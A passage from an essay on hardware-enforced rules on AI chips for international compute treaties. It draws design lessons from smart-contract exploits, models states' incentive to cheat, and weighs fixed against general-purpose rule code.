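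Treaty members would also have a vote on repairs from the start, whereas Beanstalk's attacker had to borrow votes. A state that found a software flaw could free its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign any change, leaving its rivals bound. Aarne and Petrie think even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

They use a simple model to compare agreements. A working agreement is worth 1 to each side, while losing a race to develop AI, or a catastrophe during the race, is worth 0. Breaking the agreement first pays if

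V × (1 − c) × w > 1,

where V is the value of winning the race, c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and w is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and c is 10%, cheating pays only when w is above 74%. If the other side discovers the violation quickly and responds, w may be close to 50%. But suppose a flaw frees one side's chips while the other side's stay locked, and this raises w to 80%. The left side of the formula is then 1.08, and cheating pays.

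For this reason, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement in which chips only verify what states do would probably be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules. They acknowledge a weakness in the model, which treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe. States would probably prefer defeat to catastrophe, which makes racing more tempting than the formula implies.

Violations would also be much harder to notice than thefts on a public ledger. Smart-contract developers learn from one another's losses, but maintainers of chip rules might be unable to tell a safe system from one that someone was secretly exploiting. Petrie and Aarne therefore expect treaties to rely on inspections, informers and intelligence agencies as well as on the chips. They cite Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known cases of such deception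 by a company.

### Lessons for the design

A treaty could begin with one fixed program and a few settings, such as the cap and the length of a licence. Each setting should have a permitted range, because a cap of zero would stop every chip and a cap of 10^40 would stop none. Most updates would then change a number that any official can read. Tornado Cash's voters instead had to approve a whole program, and they missed the function that let the attacker replace it. Smart-contract exploits only partly support this design. Narrow restrictions would have prevented several famous thefts, but the fixed program could still contain a bug, as Bitcoin's payment check did.

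Some parts of the system have to work whatever the current rules are, including the code that approves updates, the clock, the counter and the switch that stops the chip. If designers keep these parts in a small, separate core, they can try to prove it correct, as researchers did with Ethereum's deposit contract. The more complicated rule code could send the core a request to stop the chip, but could not reset the counter or change the signers.

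A proof that no update takes effect without k valid signatures would still hold if the list of signers became empty, so designers would also need to prove that a willing quorum can always install another update. Proofs would not secure the enclosure, because physical defences are much less suited to formal verification than software is, as Aarne and Petrie point out.

Penalties should be reversible where possible, because false alarms can trigger them. The 2024 memo suggests equipping chips with nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, to destroy them if someone tampers with them. In one version, it would ignite if the device lost power. Faults are common in large clusters. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 chips that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If tamper sensors gave one false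 alarm a year for every thousand chips, false alarms would destroy a thousand working chips a year in a fleet of a million.

A suspected breach of the rules should therefore slow or lock a chip until someone investigates. Destroying the chip makes more sense after a physical break-in, because a software lock may not stop an attacker who is already inside the enclosure. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This would also prevent a bug in the rules from destroying chips.

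New rules could start by only reporting what they would have blocked, so a bug would produce a wrong report without stopping anyone's work. The tests should include deliberate violations, since Nomad's developers mostly tried messages that the bridge was supposed to accept. The approvers could then enforce the rule on a small share of the chips before extending it to the rest. This share should be the same in every state. Aarne and Petrie note that a state that installed a stricter update late could meanwhile do things the others no longer could. Petrie and colleagues expect commercial and export-control uses to reveal major flaws before any treaty depends on the hardware.

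Paid bug-hunting could give rule code on AI chips some of the testing that thieves have given smart contracts. It is best done before release, when repairs do not need the consent of rival states. Rewards should cover flaws that would earn a thief nothing, because Parity's ownerless library survived for more than three months without attracting a thief. Sponsors could also store the key to a sum of money in a prototype, so that anyone who broke in and took the money would leave a public trace. But a rival government might pay far more for a flaw than any sponsor would, and a government that found one itself would probably leave the money alone.

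### The case for general-purpose rules

Restricting the rules too much would also be a mistake, because AI could change in ways the treaty's authors did not foresee. A cap on training compute would not limit a system that improved by computing more while it answered questions, as OpenAI's o1 did. More efficient training methods could also make runs below the cap dangerous. States might then want chips to require safety tests during training, which no change to the cap could achieve.

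If the hardware supported only a fixed list of rules, a new kind of rule would need new chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding a change to all the leading designs would take one to four years. The older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. With general-purpose rule code, the approvers could make the same change within one licence period. They could also correct a mistake in the rules, provided the approval process itself still worked.

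General code does not make every rule feasible, though. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program on a chip could decide whether a given computation is dangerous, since the harm often depends on what people do with the results. Counting operations is fairly easy, because each session's work can be summarised as a single number. A complete record of the operations on 100,000 chips would grow by about a gigabyte a second, according to Petrie and Aarne, which is too much for each device to store. A more complicated rule would need its own code to summarise that record, and that code could have bugs.

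One compromise is to build hardware that can run general-purpose rules, but to start with only the fixed program and its settings. Changing the settings might need a majority and a short review, while a new program would need the consent of nearly every approver, a longer trial and new proofs. This would let the treaty change without making every update risky.

The compromise depends on the approvers, because the hardware would still run any program they signed. Attackers who deceived enough of the signers, as happened at Bybit, could install whatever they liked. The irreversible limits on future policies that Dalrymple wants would reduce that danger, but nobody could correct them if they turned out to be wrong, which is also the weakness of the guaranteed minimum ruleset.
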